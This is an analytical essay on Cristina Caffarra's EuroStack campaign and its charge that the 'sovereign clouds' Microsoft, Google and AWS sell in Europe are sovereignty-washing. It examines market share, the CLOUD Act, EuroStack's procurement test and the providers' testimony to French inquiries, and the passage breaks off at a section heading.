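# Cristina Caffarra's case that US firms' "sovereign clouds" in Europe are sovereignty-washing

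## Caffarra, EuroStack and the "sovereign clouds" on sale in Europe

Cristina Caffarra, an Italian competition economist, chairs EuroStack, an industry campaign for European-owned digital infrastructure. She is one of the best-known critics of the "sovereign clouds" that Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) sell in Europe. A sovereign cloud is a cloud service sold with a promise that data, operations or both stay under the customer's or the region's control. Caffarra and her allies argue that a US company, and through it US law, keeps control whatever the label, and they call the practice sovereignty-washing.

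A cloud provider owns data centres and rents out the servers in them over the internet. A hospital or a tax office can rent bare computing power and storage (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS), a ready-made environment for building its own programs (platform as a service, or PaaS), or finished software such as email (software as a service, or SaaS). The provider keeps the machines running, patches the software and operates the "control plane", the layer that starts and stops services and controls who may log in. A customer who has built everything on one provider's tools cannot leave quickly.

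AI runs on the same machines. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and every answer the model gives takes more computing, so most developers and users rent that computing. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) describes cloud as the source of the computing, software components and interfaces that AI needs. Henri d'Agrain runs Cigref, an association of large French companies and public bodies that buy digital services. In April 2026 he told French deputies that AI is a cloud service like any other, and that infrastructure makes up roughly 80% of its full cost (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 36*, 2026). He was arguing against the idea that Europe has lost the cloud and should put its effort into AI instead.

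### From antitrust to industrial policy

Caffarra worked for 25 years as a consultant and expert witness in competition cases. According to her ProMarket contributor biography, *Cristina Caffarra*, she led the consultancy CRA's European competition practice, with a team of more than 100 economists, from 2006 to 2022. She then set up a European practice for the firm Keystone and left it in 2023.

Caffarra's past clients include Microsoft and Amazon, two of the three companies whose products she now attacks. OECD's *Cristina Caffarra*, a speaker biography from her time at Keystone, lists both alongside Apple, and mentions work on the investigations into Apple's App Store and Amazon's use of data. She has also disclosed work "adverse to Google and Facebook" in Tech Policy Press' *Cristina Caffarra*, and she advised US state attorneys general on their complaints against Google. Marloes de Koning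 (2025), in a profile for the Dutch newspaper NRC, adds that the European Commission was a client in its Google cases. Caffarra told de Koning that nobody pays her for her work for EuroStack.

She concluded from those years that the cases built nothing. In an essay for the online journal of CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, she writes that Europe spent a decade and a half trying to tame the US giants through antitrust and regulation, and that "No European business has been elevated or turned into a success story" as a result. She told the European computing network HiPEAC, in its *By not controlling our critical digital infrastructure, we have ceded control*, that while Europeans were regulating search engines, app stores and social networks, US companies were building data centres and laying cables.

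This fairly describes where regulators looked, but it is weaker as proof that competition policy cannot work in cloud, because Europe has barely tried it there. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's rulebook for the largest platforms, covers cloud services, but the Commission opened market investigations into them only in November 2025 and had not designated any cloud provider by June 2026. D'Agrain shares much of Caffarra's diagnosis but draws nearly the opposite lesson. He told the Assemblée nationale that a sovereignty policy should start with enforcing competition law.

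### How EuroStack grew

The campaign dates from a conference at the European Parliament on 24 September 2024. EuroStack's *Who We Are* lists five organisers: Caffarra, the economist Francesca Bria, Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal, the Green member of parliament Alexandra Geese, and Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser. The "stack" in the name refers to the layers that digital services rely on, from cables and chips up to software.

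Speakers that day were already making much of the later argument. According to a participant's record, *Euro Stack Conference notes (sept. 2024)* (2024), Whittaker warned of a "bait and switch" in which money meant for sovereign European AI ends up with foreign cloud companies. Francesco Bonfiglio, who had led Gaia-X, an earlier European cloud project, conceded that the project had produced standards but no real alternative to the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies. Several speakers wanted governments to use their own purchasing to create demand.

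Bria and Caffarra then took the idea in different directions. Bria oversaw a long policy report that most political groups in the European Parliament embraced, according to de Koning. Caffarra gathered technology executives, drafted a pitch paper in January 2025, and pressed for an industry-led project. From here on, "EuroStack" refers to her group.

EuroStack's first big public act was an open letter to the Commission's president on 14 March 2025, *European Industry Calls for Strong Commitment to Sovereign Digital Infrastructure* (2025). The signatories asked for a formal requirement that the public sector "Buy European", a fund for sovereign infrastructure, and a certification scheme to protect the most sensitive data from foreign laws. They said they did not aim to exclude non-European companies. NBC Connecticut reported that the more than 90 first signatories included Airbus, Dassault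 Systèmes and the French cloud company OVHcloud. The list later grew to nearly 300.

The group announced the foundation on 30 October 2025, in EuroStack's *A foundation to BUILD* (2025), and Caffarra and Frank Karlitschek registered it in Berlin in November. Karlitschek runs Nextcloud, which makes open-source office software. EuroStack lists him on the first board with the heads of the secure email provider Proton, the search engine Ecosia, and the software companies Probabl, Abilian and Upsun. In *EuroStack Foundation*, heise online also names Achim Weiss of the German cloud provider IONOS as a founding member.

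EuroStack says it is not a lobby and that its advocates are not paid for the work. But its board members run companies that would gain if governments moved contracts away from Microsoft, Google and AWS. Their figures should be checked for that reason, though their knowledge of the market shouldn't be dismissed. Bert Hubert, a Dutch technologist who had joined the active core, made a sharper criticism. He left by the end of 2025, having concluded that the campaign was trying to connect "customers who don't want to buy with suppliers who don't want to make". He told de Koning that the large European cloud companies, including IONOS and OVHcloud, should have been leading the fight but were not.

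### How much of the market the US firms hold

In her CEPA essay, Caffarra says the three US hyperscalers supply "between 80 and 90%" of the cloud computing that European customers use. The Commission puts their share at over 70% and that of European providers at 15%, down from 29% in 2017 but almost unchanged since 2022.

The Commission's numbers match those in Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) so closely that both probably come from the same estimate. Synergy, a US market research firm, counts IaaS, PaaS and private clouds that a provider hosts for a customer. The remaining 15% or so belongs to smaller US and Asian companies. Synergy also found that European providers more than tripled their cloud revenue between 2017 and 2024. They lost share because the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion.

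Caffarra cites no source for her range, but two published figures fall inside it. The first is the share that European providers do not hold, which is 85% on Synergy's count and includes the smaller US and Asian firms. The second comes from a study that Cigref commissioned, Asterès' *La Dépendance technologique aux softwares & cloud services américains* (2025). Asterès put the US share of European companies' spending on cloud and software at 83%, or about €264 billion a year after narrowing the sum to what benefits the US economy. EuroStack (2025) used that study in a second open letter, of 6 May, to state that over 80% of large companies' cloud and software spending goes to US providers. That figure covers all US providers and includes a great deal of software. Caffarra's range for the three hyperscalers may therefore derive from figures for all non-European or all American providers.

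Both estimates are too rough to settle the figure to within a few percentage points. Asterès interviewed the chief information officers of six large companies and extrapolated from their answers. D'Agrain, under oath, defended the result as robust in its order of magnitude after checks against the size of the market. He also pointed out that neither Eurostat nor the European Central Bank nor the IMF had the data to do better. Synergy appears to leave out SaaS and does not publish its method. Copenhagen Economics rightly objects to the unpublished method in *Cloud Computing Sector in Europe* (2026), a brief AWS paid for. About 70% is the better-supported figure for the three firms' share of cloud infrastructure, and Caffarra's is too high. Her broader point about dependence still clearly holds at 70%.

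### What is on sale

US companies have sold sovereign clouds in Europe since about 2020, when the EU's highest court struck down the main legal arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. Arun Sukumar (2025), in *Tech’s ‘Sovereignty Washing’ in Europe Will Ripple in the Global South*, distinguishes those early products, which were mostly a response to privacy law, from the versions that appeared after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. The newer ones respond to the fear that Washington might order a US company to cut Europeans off from its services.

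The products share a label and differ in who owns the operating company, who runs the machines and who writes the software.

| Arrangement | Owner | Day-to-day operator | Technology | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU region with added controls | US company | US company, with limits on access from outside Europe | US company's own | Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud, Google Cloud Data Boundary |
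| Separate EU subsidiary | US company, through EU companies | The subsidiary's staff in the EU | US parent's | AWS European Sovereign Cloud |
| European operator | European companies, sometimes with a US partner | The European operator | Licensed from Google or Microsoft | S3NS, Bleu, Delos |
| Disconnected installation | Customer or a local operator, in most cases | Customer, local operator or supplier | Google's or Microsoft's | Google Cloud Air-Gapped, Microsoft Azure Local |

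In the first arrangement, which changes least, the customer uses the company's ordinary European data centres with extra promises and tools. Microsoft keeps customer data and usage metadata inside what it calls the EU Data Boundary, and it has promised that staff living in Europe will approve and monitor any remote access by engineers elsewhere. Both Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys outside the provider's systems. Sukumar points to a gap in the early products' staffing promises, which covered where staff were based but not their citizenship.

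AWS went further and built a separate cloud. Its European Sovereign Cloud has been live since January 2026, starting in the German state of Brandenburg. It has a European parent company with three subsidiaries, its own system for translating web addresses into machine addresses, and its own authority for issuing the certificates that prove a website's identity. Losing the connection to the rest of AWS should therefore disrupt it less than it would an ordinary AWS region. Amazon in the United States still ultimately owns the European parent company.

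Customers of S3NS, Bleu and Delos buy from a European company rather than directly from the US supplier. Thales, the French defence and electronics group, controls S3NS, which runs Google's technology. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, and the German software company SAP owns Delos; both services run Microsoft's technology. A partnership that uses S3NS, led by the Belgian telecoms company Proximus, was one of four winners of a Commission tender worth up to €180 million over six years, according to Copenhagen Economics. US authorities would find it harder to get data through an order to Google when a French company holds that data, but the French company still depends on Google for updates and fixes.

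Disconnected installations run on hardware in the customer's or a local operator's building, with no link to the supplier's cloud. Google describes its version as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Google therefore cannot switch it off remotely, but the customer loses some of the advantages of cloud computing, because capacity is limited to the machines on site and someone has to bring in updates by hand.

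Caffarra's group tends to treat all of this as one phenomenon, but the differences in the table are large, and a criticism that clearly applies to the first row may not apply to the third.

### The law behind the worry

The US law that critics cite most often grew out of a dispute over one email account. In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the account in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were stored on a server in Dublin. It argued that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 did not authorise searches abroad. The government answered that the search would take place in the United States, because Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from there.

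An appeals court sided with Microsoft in July 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but before it ruled, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, in March with Microsoft's support. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the act, and in April the Supreme Court declared the old case moot.

The Act's central provision requires a provider to preserve or disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Keeping data on servers in Europe, as most early sovereign clouds promised, therefore stopped being a defence. The question became whether the provider controls the data, and the Act does not define control. In civil litigation, where the same phrase is used, some US judges ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the material, and others ask whether it could obtain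 it in practice. A parent company that wholly owns a subsidiary will often meet either test. The Act applies to any provider under US jurisdiction, which can include a European company that does enough business in the United States.

It does not give officials unrestricted access to the servers. To read the contents of messages or files, investigators normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. They can get some other records with a court order, which has a lower standard, and basic subscriber details with a subpoena.

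The Act also lets a provider ask a court, within 14 days, to cancel or narrow a demand if the customer is neither a US person nor resident in the United States and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The judge then weighs the interests of both countries. This option is limited for Europeans because a government qualifies only if it has a data-sharing agreement with Washington under the Act. The United Kingdom and Australia have signed one. The EU opened negotiations in 2019. Without an agreement, a provider has to rely on comity, the older and vaguer doctrine that courts should respect foreign law where they can.

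The critics Sukumar describes cite both the CLOUD Act and another US law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). D'Agrain named section 702 of FISA as the best-known way for a foreign power to get lawful, secret access to data. It allows intelligence agencies, not prosecutors, to target foreigners abroad without an individual warrant for each one. Neither law provides a "kill switch", the power to suspend a service others depend on. That power would more likely come through sanctions or export controls.

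### "Sovereignty-washing"

The term "sovereignty-washing" follows the pattern of "greenwashing", which describes companies pretending to be sustainable. It is unclear who first used it, and there is no good evidence that Caffarra did. Sukumar already treated it as a common charge on 9 October 2025, three weeks before EuroStack announced its foundation, and credited it to critics in general. He defines it as offering a service that "cosmetically addresses data governance" without giving European regulators meaningful control. At the founding conference in 2024, the computer scientist Carmela Troncoso used a similar term when she warned of "privacy-washing".

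EuroStack adopted the term "sovereignty-washing" and applied it to ownership. When it announced its foundation, it complained of being "under siege" from projects that use the language of independence while relying on non-European infrastructure. Stéfane Fermigier of Abilian, who sits on EuroStack's board, told HiPEAC that foreign suppliers use marketing and "superficial corporate structures" to look compliant. That definition covers both misleading advertisements and subsidiaries like AWS's, which is why EuroStack's own test begins with the nationality of the ultimate parent company.

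Others object to the label for reasons that do not help EuroStack. Sukumar thinks the new products are disingenuous, but he also worries that they change too much. By building separate address and certificate systems for Europe, US companies may show governments elsewhere that pressure can split the internet along national lines. D'Agrain told the French deputies that sovereignty belongs to states, and that calling any cloud sovereign, whoever owns it, is often a kind of intellectual laziness.

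## Caffarra's argument that control follows ownership

Press reports in December 2025 quoted Caffarra as saying that a company under US extraterritorial law "cannot be considered sovereign for Europe". Her reasoning is that a company based in the United States must obey US law, whatever contract it signs with a European customer. Operating through a subsidiary in Dublin doesn't change this, because the parent controls the subsidiary. Putting the servers in Europe and hiring Europeans to run them therefore leaves the service within the US government's reach.

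Most of the legal detail comes from EuroStack's collective work rather than Caffarra's own essays. The main text is EuroStack Industry Initiative's *A Proposed Framework for a "Buy European" Regulation of Strategic Digital Procurement* (2025). Several supporters wrote it together, without claiming to speak for everyone who signed the open letter. It uses the term "organized hypocrisy" for a provider promising to follow EU data protection law while its own government can order it to hand the data over. A briefing note of the same date and title (EuroStack Industry Initiative, 2025) makes the stronger claim that a provider with a non-European parent is "legally incapable of resisting disclosure orders".

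Microsoft resisted the warrant for the Dublin emails for more than four years, so it is too strong to say that a US company cannot refuse a demand for data. But a US company cannot lawfully refuse once it has lost in court, and Caffarra's argument needs only this weaker claim.

Others make the same point about subsidiaries. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, warns in *Get over your X* that Washington could extend restrictions to a company's foreign subsidiaries and sue the parent. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said on television in November 2026 that US providers now build sovereign services that leak no data. Beckedahl (2026), in *Souveränitäswashing erreicht die Bundesregierung*, answered that a German company with German staff and a new label still has the same corporation behind it. He compared the label to "light" on cigarette packets, which the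 EU banned as misleading.

### Why Caffarra distrusts contracts

In work under her own name, Caffarra writes as an economist and discusses bargaining more than warrants. In her CEPA essay, she mentions that some hyperscalers have promised to sue the Trump administration rather than break their obligations to European customers. She asks how credible the promise is but does not discuss the law.

She gave a fuller reason for distrusting such promises in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026). The essay attacks a proposal that US companies supply the AI models and Europe supplies the factories, under a contract that shares the profits and keeps the factories' data local. Caffarra replies that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on having alternatives. A manufacturer that has built its production around one model and the cloud it runs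 on has no alternative, so the supplier can change the terms. She thinks long-term contracts are "almost never enforceable" against such changes.

Economists call this the hold-up problem. Caffarra cites the app stores as a precedent. European developers expected fair access and a fair share of the revenue, but there were two stores and two million apps, so the stores had little need to offer either.

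Courts enforce long contracts all the time, so "almost never" is an exaggeration. Her sounder point is that nobody can write a contract that covers everything a supplier might change over ten years. A bigger problem is that hold-up doesn't depend on nationality, since a European supplier can also exploit a customer who can't easily leave. In *Again: EuroStack is an Industrial Project*, a post on her Substack newsletter, Caffarra dismisses this worry because she expects European suppliers to remain too small and scattered to have market power for years. But a customer can be stuck with a small supplier if leaving costs more than staying. Her argument about contracts therefore supports open standards and easy switching at least as much as it supports European ownership.

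### The kill switch and the money

Caffarra also worries that providers could suspend service. "Critically, we do not own the 'kill switch'," she writes in the CEPA essay, and she points to the International Criminal Court and Greenland as reasons to think politicians might use infrastructure to extract concessions. Some of the protections on sale do little against this. For example, a provider that can't read a customer's files because only the customer holds the encryption keys can still turn off the servers.

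Caffarra (2026), though, says in *The ‘Sovereignty’ Narratives That Don’t Help Europe* that her main motive is "value capture and growth", which she contrasts with talk of democracy and European values. In *Again*, she also insists that the mission predates Trump's return and has nothing to do with dislike of US technology companies, which she calls extremely capable.

Caffarra also argues on economic grounds that Europe's spending on US clouds pays for research and investment elsewhere. In *Sabotaging Europe’s Tech Efforts*, a Substack post from early 2026, she grants that a few European firms earn money by reselling US technology, but says that most of the value leaves Europe, which shrinks its tax base. She adds that suppliers from an economy with different strengths will steer innovation to suit that economy. She wants technology built around Europe's strengths in machinery, advanced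 manufacturing and aerospace.

EuroStack has published two different figures for the outflow. *Fact from Fiction* puts payments to non-European cloud and software providers at €264 billion a year, the sum Asterès estimated for US providers alone. The EuroStack Industry Initiative briefing note gives €360 billion a year in "economic value" and cites no source. Neither figure represents a net loss, because European customers received services for their money.

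Caffarra addresses an objection from the economist Paul Krugman. Productivity has risen faster in the western United States, where the technology industry is, than in the rest of the country, but ordinary people's living standards have not risen faster there. Krugman concludes that Europe may be lucky to lack such an industry. Caffarra answers in *Again* that digital technology feeds into every other sector, so a Europe with its own capabilities could use them in defence, energy and manufacturing. She also says that sovereignty "has value per se".

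Krugman's comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers regions of one country, which share a federal budget, while Europe has no such claim on American profits. Caffarra's reply is also inconclusive, because a German machine maker can adopt AI from a supplier with no European owners, and she doesn't estimate how much more it would gain from a European supplier.

### AI as infrastructure and as an opening

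Caffarra regards AI as a use of cloud, software and data, so she extends her view of cloud to AI. In *The ‘Sovereignty’ Narratives* she argues that AI is not sovereign if it is trained or run on a hyperscaler's machines. In *Sabotaging Europe's Tech Efforts* she compares cloud and AI computing to traditional critical infrastructure because they now hold sensitive state data, support command and control, help emergency services respond and keep the economy running. She concludes that governments should stop buying them like ordinary commercial goods.

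Caffarra concedes that Europe cannot currently create a laboratory to match the top three in the United States, and that most of the value in AI will go to computing and the core models. She places her hopes in industrial AI, where European manufacturers have the expertise and the data, and in smaller specialised models that need not be cut-down versions of the largest ones.

This is why the proposal to pair US models with European factories alarms her. A model used throughout a company would take in its trade secrets, customer contracts, prices, margins and correspondence. The suppliers' side says the data would stay in a local installation, but Caffarra asks why anyone should believe it. She cites no case of such data leaking, and a disconnected installation would partly address her concern.

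She is just as hostile to a plan for Europe to give hyperscalers permits and cheap French nuclear power for new data centres in exchange for access to the best US models. The buildings would be "formally under European jurisdiction", she writes in *The ‘Sovereignty’ Narratives*, but access to the models would remain "at the whims of Washington". European companies know how to build data centres and could find the money, but they lack assured demand, whereas a hyperscaler can fill new capacity with its existing customers.

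For models, Caffarra points to open-weight systems, whose developers publish the trained model for others to download and run. She says these systems, many of them Chinese, have significantly narrowed the gap with the leading US models. They complicate the idea that control follows ownership, because a Chinese developer can't switch off a copy already running on a server in Stuttgart, though it can decline to publish its next model.

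### The "Buy European" paper

In her 2026 essays, Caffarra mostly discusses the hyperscalers as a group. She welcomes particular moves to European providers, such as Airbus choosing Scaleway and the Dutch central bank choosing StackIt, but she doesn't assess the US products individually. EuroStack's September 2025 paper contains tests specific enough to do that.

The EuroStack Industry Initiative wants a binding EU regulation for public purchases of strategic digital technology, including cloud and AI. Public bodies would have to buy from a "Sovereign European Provider" unless no viable European alternative existed. Its paper is meant to prevent two problems. One is the "Irish subsidiary" loophole, in which a foreign company counts as European because it has set up a local company. The other is the "sovereign prison", in which data is stored safely in Europe but depends completely on closed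 foreign technology that the customer can neither inspect nor leave.

The definition has five dimensions, which apply in three levels.

| Level | Dimension | Main requirements | Use in a tender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jurisdiction and governance | Every parent company based in Europe; over 50% of ultimate voting rights in European hands; no decisive foreign influence; insulation from foreign law | Pass or fail |
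| 2 | Technical | Open standards; mostly open-source core software; source code open to inspection; a binding exit plan | Minimum standards, then points |
| 2 | Operational | Data centres, control plane and staff with privileged access all in Europe | Minimum standards, then points |
| 2 | Data | All data, backups and logs in Europe; encryption that keeps the provider out | Minimum standards, then points |
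| 3 | Economic | Over half of research and development on the core technology in Europe; no punitive fees for leaving | Points that can decide between qualified bidders |

The first level is the jurisdiction gate. A public body would check company registers and ownership declarations before considering the service or the price, and would reject any bidder that failed even one criterion. "Europe" here means the EU, the European Economic Area and the European Free Trade Association, so it includes Switzerland but not the United Kingdom. A British cloud company would therefore fail for the same reason as an American one.

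At the second level, the buyer can adjust the standards to the contract. National security data would need the highest rating on all three dimensions. Health records would need the highest rating on data and operations but only a high rating on technology. The order of the levels reflects EuroStack's legal argument that technical guarantees are worth little if a foreign government can override them.

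### Taking one provider through the test

Suppose a US cloud company sets up a German subsidiary, hires only EU residents to run it, keeps every server in Germany and lets customers hold their own encryption keys. AWS's European Sovereign Cloud resembles this. Roden notes in *The sovereign cloud that isn't* (2026) that it also bills separately in euros. Now suppose the German subsidiary bids to host a health ministry's patient records.

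The subsidiary fails the first criterion because the rule covers the whole chain of ownership and, although the subsidiary is based in Germany, its ultimate parent is in the United States. The ministry rejects the bid without reading the technical offer. The subsidiary would also have failed the second criterion, because the US parent holds all the ultimate voting rights, and very probably the third, because the service uses technology that the parent owns and that US export controls could cover.

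If the ministry had read on, it would have found a fairly good offer. The servers and staff are where the EuroStack Industry Initiative wants them, and the customer alone controls the keys, which is one of the protections the Initiative accepts for data. The control plane would also pass if it ran entirely from Germany. The weak points would be the closed software and, at the third level, research done mostly in the United States. The US company has spent its money on the second level, which cannot help it pass the first.

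Selling the subsidiary to European owners might not be enough for it to qualify. If a French company bought it and ran the same software under licence, much as S3NS runs Google's, the subsidiary would meet the headquarters and voting tests. But EuroStack counts dependence on a technology licence as a possible form of decisive foreign influence, and the third criterion rules out restrictive licences and export controls that a foreign government could use to disrupt the service. On a plain reading, S3NS, Bleu and Delos would be at serious risk of failing the gate despite their European owners.

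If the third criterion is read just as literally, it could disqualify many of EuroStack's own supporters, because a European cloud that depends on US-designed chips also depends on US export controls. EuroStack probably didn't intend this, since the paper covers foreign hardware at the second level and asks there only for a plan to reduce the dependence. But the wording leaves the boundary unclear, which is a defect in a test meant to give a yes or no.

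### A share of public spending, or an absolute bar

Caffarra describes her aims in much milder terms than these. She writes in *Sabotaging Europe's Tech Efforts* that EuroStack never used the word "decouple". In *Again*, she writes that US companies are "here to stay" and that Europe needs to control "at least part" of the technology it uses. In the CEPA essay, she asks governments to assign "a portion of new contracts" to European suppliers.

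The figure of 20 or 30% is an example de Koning gives when paraphrasing the group's message. Caffarra does not demand that figure in her essays. She wants a reserved share because she thinks nobody will build products without a realistic prospect of selling them, and that European firms can't match the free years and discounts hyperscalers use to win new customers. She blames the failure of the EU's first Chips Act on the same neglect of demand.

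A government could combine a share with a gate. If it decided that a quarter of its digital purchasing was strategic, it could apply the gate to that quarter and leave the rest open to everyone. US companies would be barred from some contracts but could still compete for most, which would be consistent with Caffarra's assurance that she does not want to exclude foreign vendors from Europe.

The EuroStack Industry Initiative begins its paper by asking for "a portion of public sector demand", but sets no ceiling. It defines the scope by type of technology and describes the public sector's digital infrastructure as indispensable for national security. Unless buyers could often show that no viable European alternative existed, the gate would exclude US companies from most public cloud contracts, far more than 30%. EuroStack could fix this by listing the kinds of contract that count as strategic.

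Caffarra's economic argument supports the 30% share, which would give European companies customers. But a government could fill that share with websites and meeting software while keeping tax records on a US cloud. EuroStack's legal argument supports the gate, which protects the tax records but would do less for European industry if it covered only a few very sensitive systems.

By July 2026 Caffarra was arguing in *The ‘Sovereignty’ Narratives* that the Commission's June proposals were disappointing, that businesses should stop waiting for the institutions, and that the project "must be a private initiative or bust".

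### Whether European ownership is necessary or enough

The EuroStack Industry Initiative's own paper shows that European ownership is not enough. It warns that a provider can be "legally European but remain a technological vassal", and everything after its ownership tests is meant to prevent this. European owners may also do enough business in the United States to come under US jurisdiction. The paper would require even approved providers to challenge foreign demands for data in court, which makes sense only if they can still receive such demands. Owners can also sell to a non-European company, which is one of the threats that EuroStack's compulsory exit plan is meant to cover.

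Whether ownership is necessary depends on who runs the service. Caffarra's argument is strong when the supplier operates the machines and updates the software from day to day, because the supplier's owner can usually compel it to act, and no promise about staff or servers fully removes that power. The argument is weaker when the customer runs the software on its own machines. A town hall that runs open-source software this way does not depend on where the programmers live, because the licence lets it keep using and changing the code. A disconnected copy of Google's or Microsoft's cloud falls in between, because the supplier can still stop sending security fixes and the customer has no right to write its own.

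## Whether US authorities can reach or cut off these services

US authorities could order a cloud provider to hand over a European customer's data or to stop serving that customer. Protection against one order may not help with the other. For example, a separate European data centre might keep running after a cut-off, but its owner might still have to hand over data.

### The providers' defence

On 13 May 2026, representatives of Microsoft, Google and AWS testified under oath to French deputies investigating digital dependence. The transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), sets out their case at length.

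Corine de Bilbao, who runs Microsoft France, said the CLOUD Act does not let US authorities browse customers' files, because a judge must approve each demand for their contents. Microsoft passes such demands to the customer and challenges them in court, as its contracts now require. She said the company had won a US federal court case over an order under FISA, the foreign intelligence law. But her point about judges applies to criminal warrants, not to surveillance under section 702 of FISA.

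AWS has relied more on organisation and engineering. Only European staff run its European Sovereign Cloud from day to day, and a company set up in Europe manages the security keys. Its Nitro hardware is designed to stop AWS's own operators from reading customers' data. Microsoft has also promised that a board of European nationals only will oversee its European data centres, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says it'll protect EU cloud customers from shutdown demands*.

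The companies also pointed to their records. De Bilbao said Microsoft had never disclosed a European public administration's data, and had one case involving a private company in the past three years. Arnaud David of AWS said no request, including secret ones, had led AWS to give the US government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States. Google was less precise. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, its cloud public affairs director, said US rules allow it to publish only broad ranges for FISA requests, such as 0 to 500.

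Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, reasonably asked how a company could publish an exact count if some of the orders were secret. The sworn statements are good evidence that criminal investigators have rarely, if ever, obtained European public-sector data from these companies, but weaker evidence that the same is true of intelligence agencies.

Flyingpenguin's blog post *The Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers* cites a figure from Microsoft's transparency report of 115 warrants in six months for content that Microsoft stored outside the United States. The post assumes that Microsoft handed over the data each time. The figure is compatible with de Bilbao's testimony, because her claim of no disclosures covered only public bodies and Microsoft also runs email for private individuals. If the figure is right, US investigators ask for data stored abroad quite often.

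The deputies had more trouble finding out what happens when a company loses in court. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked several times whether it would then have to hand over the data. De Bilbao talked again about Microsoft's safeguards and offered a written answer, and David called the question hypothetical. Geraud de Lescazes said Google obeys judges in every country where it operates. None of them claimed a right to refuse a final order.

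### What Microsoft told the French Senate

Microsoft had already given a plainer answer when Anton Carniaux, its director of public and legal affairs in France, testified under oath to a Senate inquiry into public procurement on 10 June 2025. According to PPC Land, he was asked to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without explicit French authorisation. heise online's *Not sovereign* adds that the exchange concerned data Microsoft receives through UGAP, which buys for schools, town halls and other public bodies.

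Carniaux said he could not guarantee it. He added that it had never happened. ActuIA reports that he said in the same hearing that Microsoft provides the data if compelled to.

Carniaux was asked for an absolute promise about the future and declined to give one. He did not describe routine access by US authorities, though critics have cited his testimony as proof that European data is unprotected. His testimony does support Caffarra on the legal point, because Microsoft cannot promise to keep public-sector data from US authorities, even if it has always done so.

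Carniaux later left Microsoft. Latombe told the 2026 hearing that the company had dismissed Carniaux within days of his testimony. De Bilbao answered that Carniaux's departure was unrelated to the testimony.

### One warrant, three kinds of cloud

Suppose a US prosecutor investigating bribery obtains a warrant for the files of one official at a French regional health agency. Whether the prosecutor gets the files depends on which kind of sovereign cloud the agency bought.

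If the agency uses Microsoft's own European region, the prosecutor serves the warrant on Microsoft in the United States. Microsoft controls the European data centres, so it can't refuse on the grounds that the files are in France, but it can argue that disclosure would break European law. Richard (2025) explains in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate, that this argument has some force because under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign court's order for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. A US judge may still decide that the investigation matters more. Microsoft would then have to produce the account details, login records and files, and the files would be readable if Microsoft held the keys.

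To get files from AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, the prosecutor would serve Amazon in the United States. Richard says the CLOUD Act covers data held by US companies' foreign subsidiaries. The German subsidiary's managers might refuse to hand over the files, and Amazon could tell the judge that it has no practical access to them. The prosecutor would reply that Amazon owns the subsidiary and can replace its managers. How a judge would rule is uncertain, partly because US courts disagree about what "control" means.

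If Amazon lost, the subsidiary could supply account records and anything it could decrypt. David argued that a provider can only hand over what it can technically access, and that Nitro leaves AWS unable to comply. That would be a strong defence for data in a running virtual machine. The defence is less clear for stored files that AWS has encrypted with keys it manages. Julien Lépine, another AWS representative, told the Assemblée nationale that this arrangement was the default.

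If the agency uses S3NS, which Thales controls, a warrant served on Google would probably produce nothing, because Google doesn't have the files. Google owns 5% of S3NS and has an observer's seat without a vote or veto. It leaves software updates on a quarantined server, and Thales alone decides whether to install them.

The prosecutor could ask the French authorities for help under a legal assistance treaty, or pursue Thales, which does business in the United States. In the second case, a US court would have to decide whether a Thales company within its jurisdiction controlled S3NS's data. The French state is Thales's largest shareholder and would probably object. S3NS protects data from US authorities much better than the other two products do, even though its Google licence could make it fail EuroStack's jurisdiction gate.

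S3NS also holds SecNumCloud, a security qualification from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. To qualify, a company must have its head office in the EU, and non-European shareholders may hold no more than 24% of its capital or voting rights individually and 39% together. So France already uses an ownership test, but a company can pass it while running American software.

### When customer-held keys help

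Microsoft and AWS both encrypt stored data by default. This protects a customer against someone who steals a disk, but not against a warrant if the provider also has the key.

A customer can instead keep the encryption key. If a hospital encrypts old scans before uploading them and stores the only key in its own building, Microsoft can give a prosecutor only the scrambled files and related records, such as who logged in and when. This gives backups and archives very strong protection, whoever owns the cloud.

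Few customers may be managing their own encryption keys. ANSSI told Richard that encryption does not adequately protect against foreign laws, notably because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud as well. Neither Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, nor Lépine could tell the Assemblée nationale what share of customers manage their own.

The protection also weakens when the cloud has to process the data. If the hospital uses an AI service to summarise its patients' records, the hospital's key must first unlock them, because the model needs readable text. The records and the summaries are then readable on the provider's machines for a time. The same is true of a service that searches email or lets several people edit a document.

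Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by letting a computer process data without decrypting it. Lépine said AWS has no widely available version. Today the companies can offer confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts data only inside a protected area of the machine. In Microsoft's version, the system checks that the expected software is running before releasing the key. Limantour said only the processor can then access the unencrypted data.

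This would make the prosecutor's warrant much harder to carry out. But the customer would have to trust the chip's designer and the company that writes the surrounding software, and in a US cloud at least one of them is American. For AI services, customer-held keys therefore reduce how much a provider can see but don't settle who controls the provider.

### European companies can receive foreign orders too

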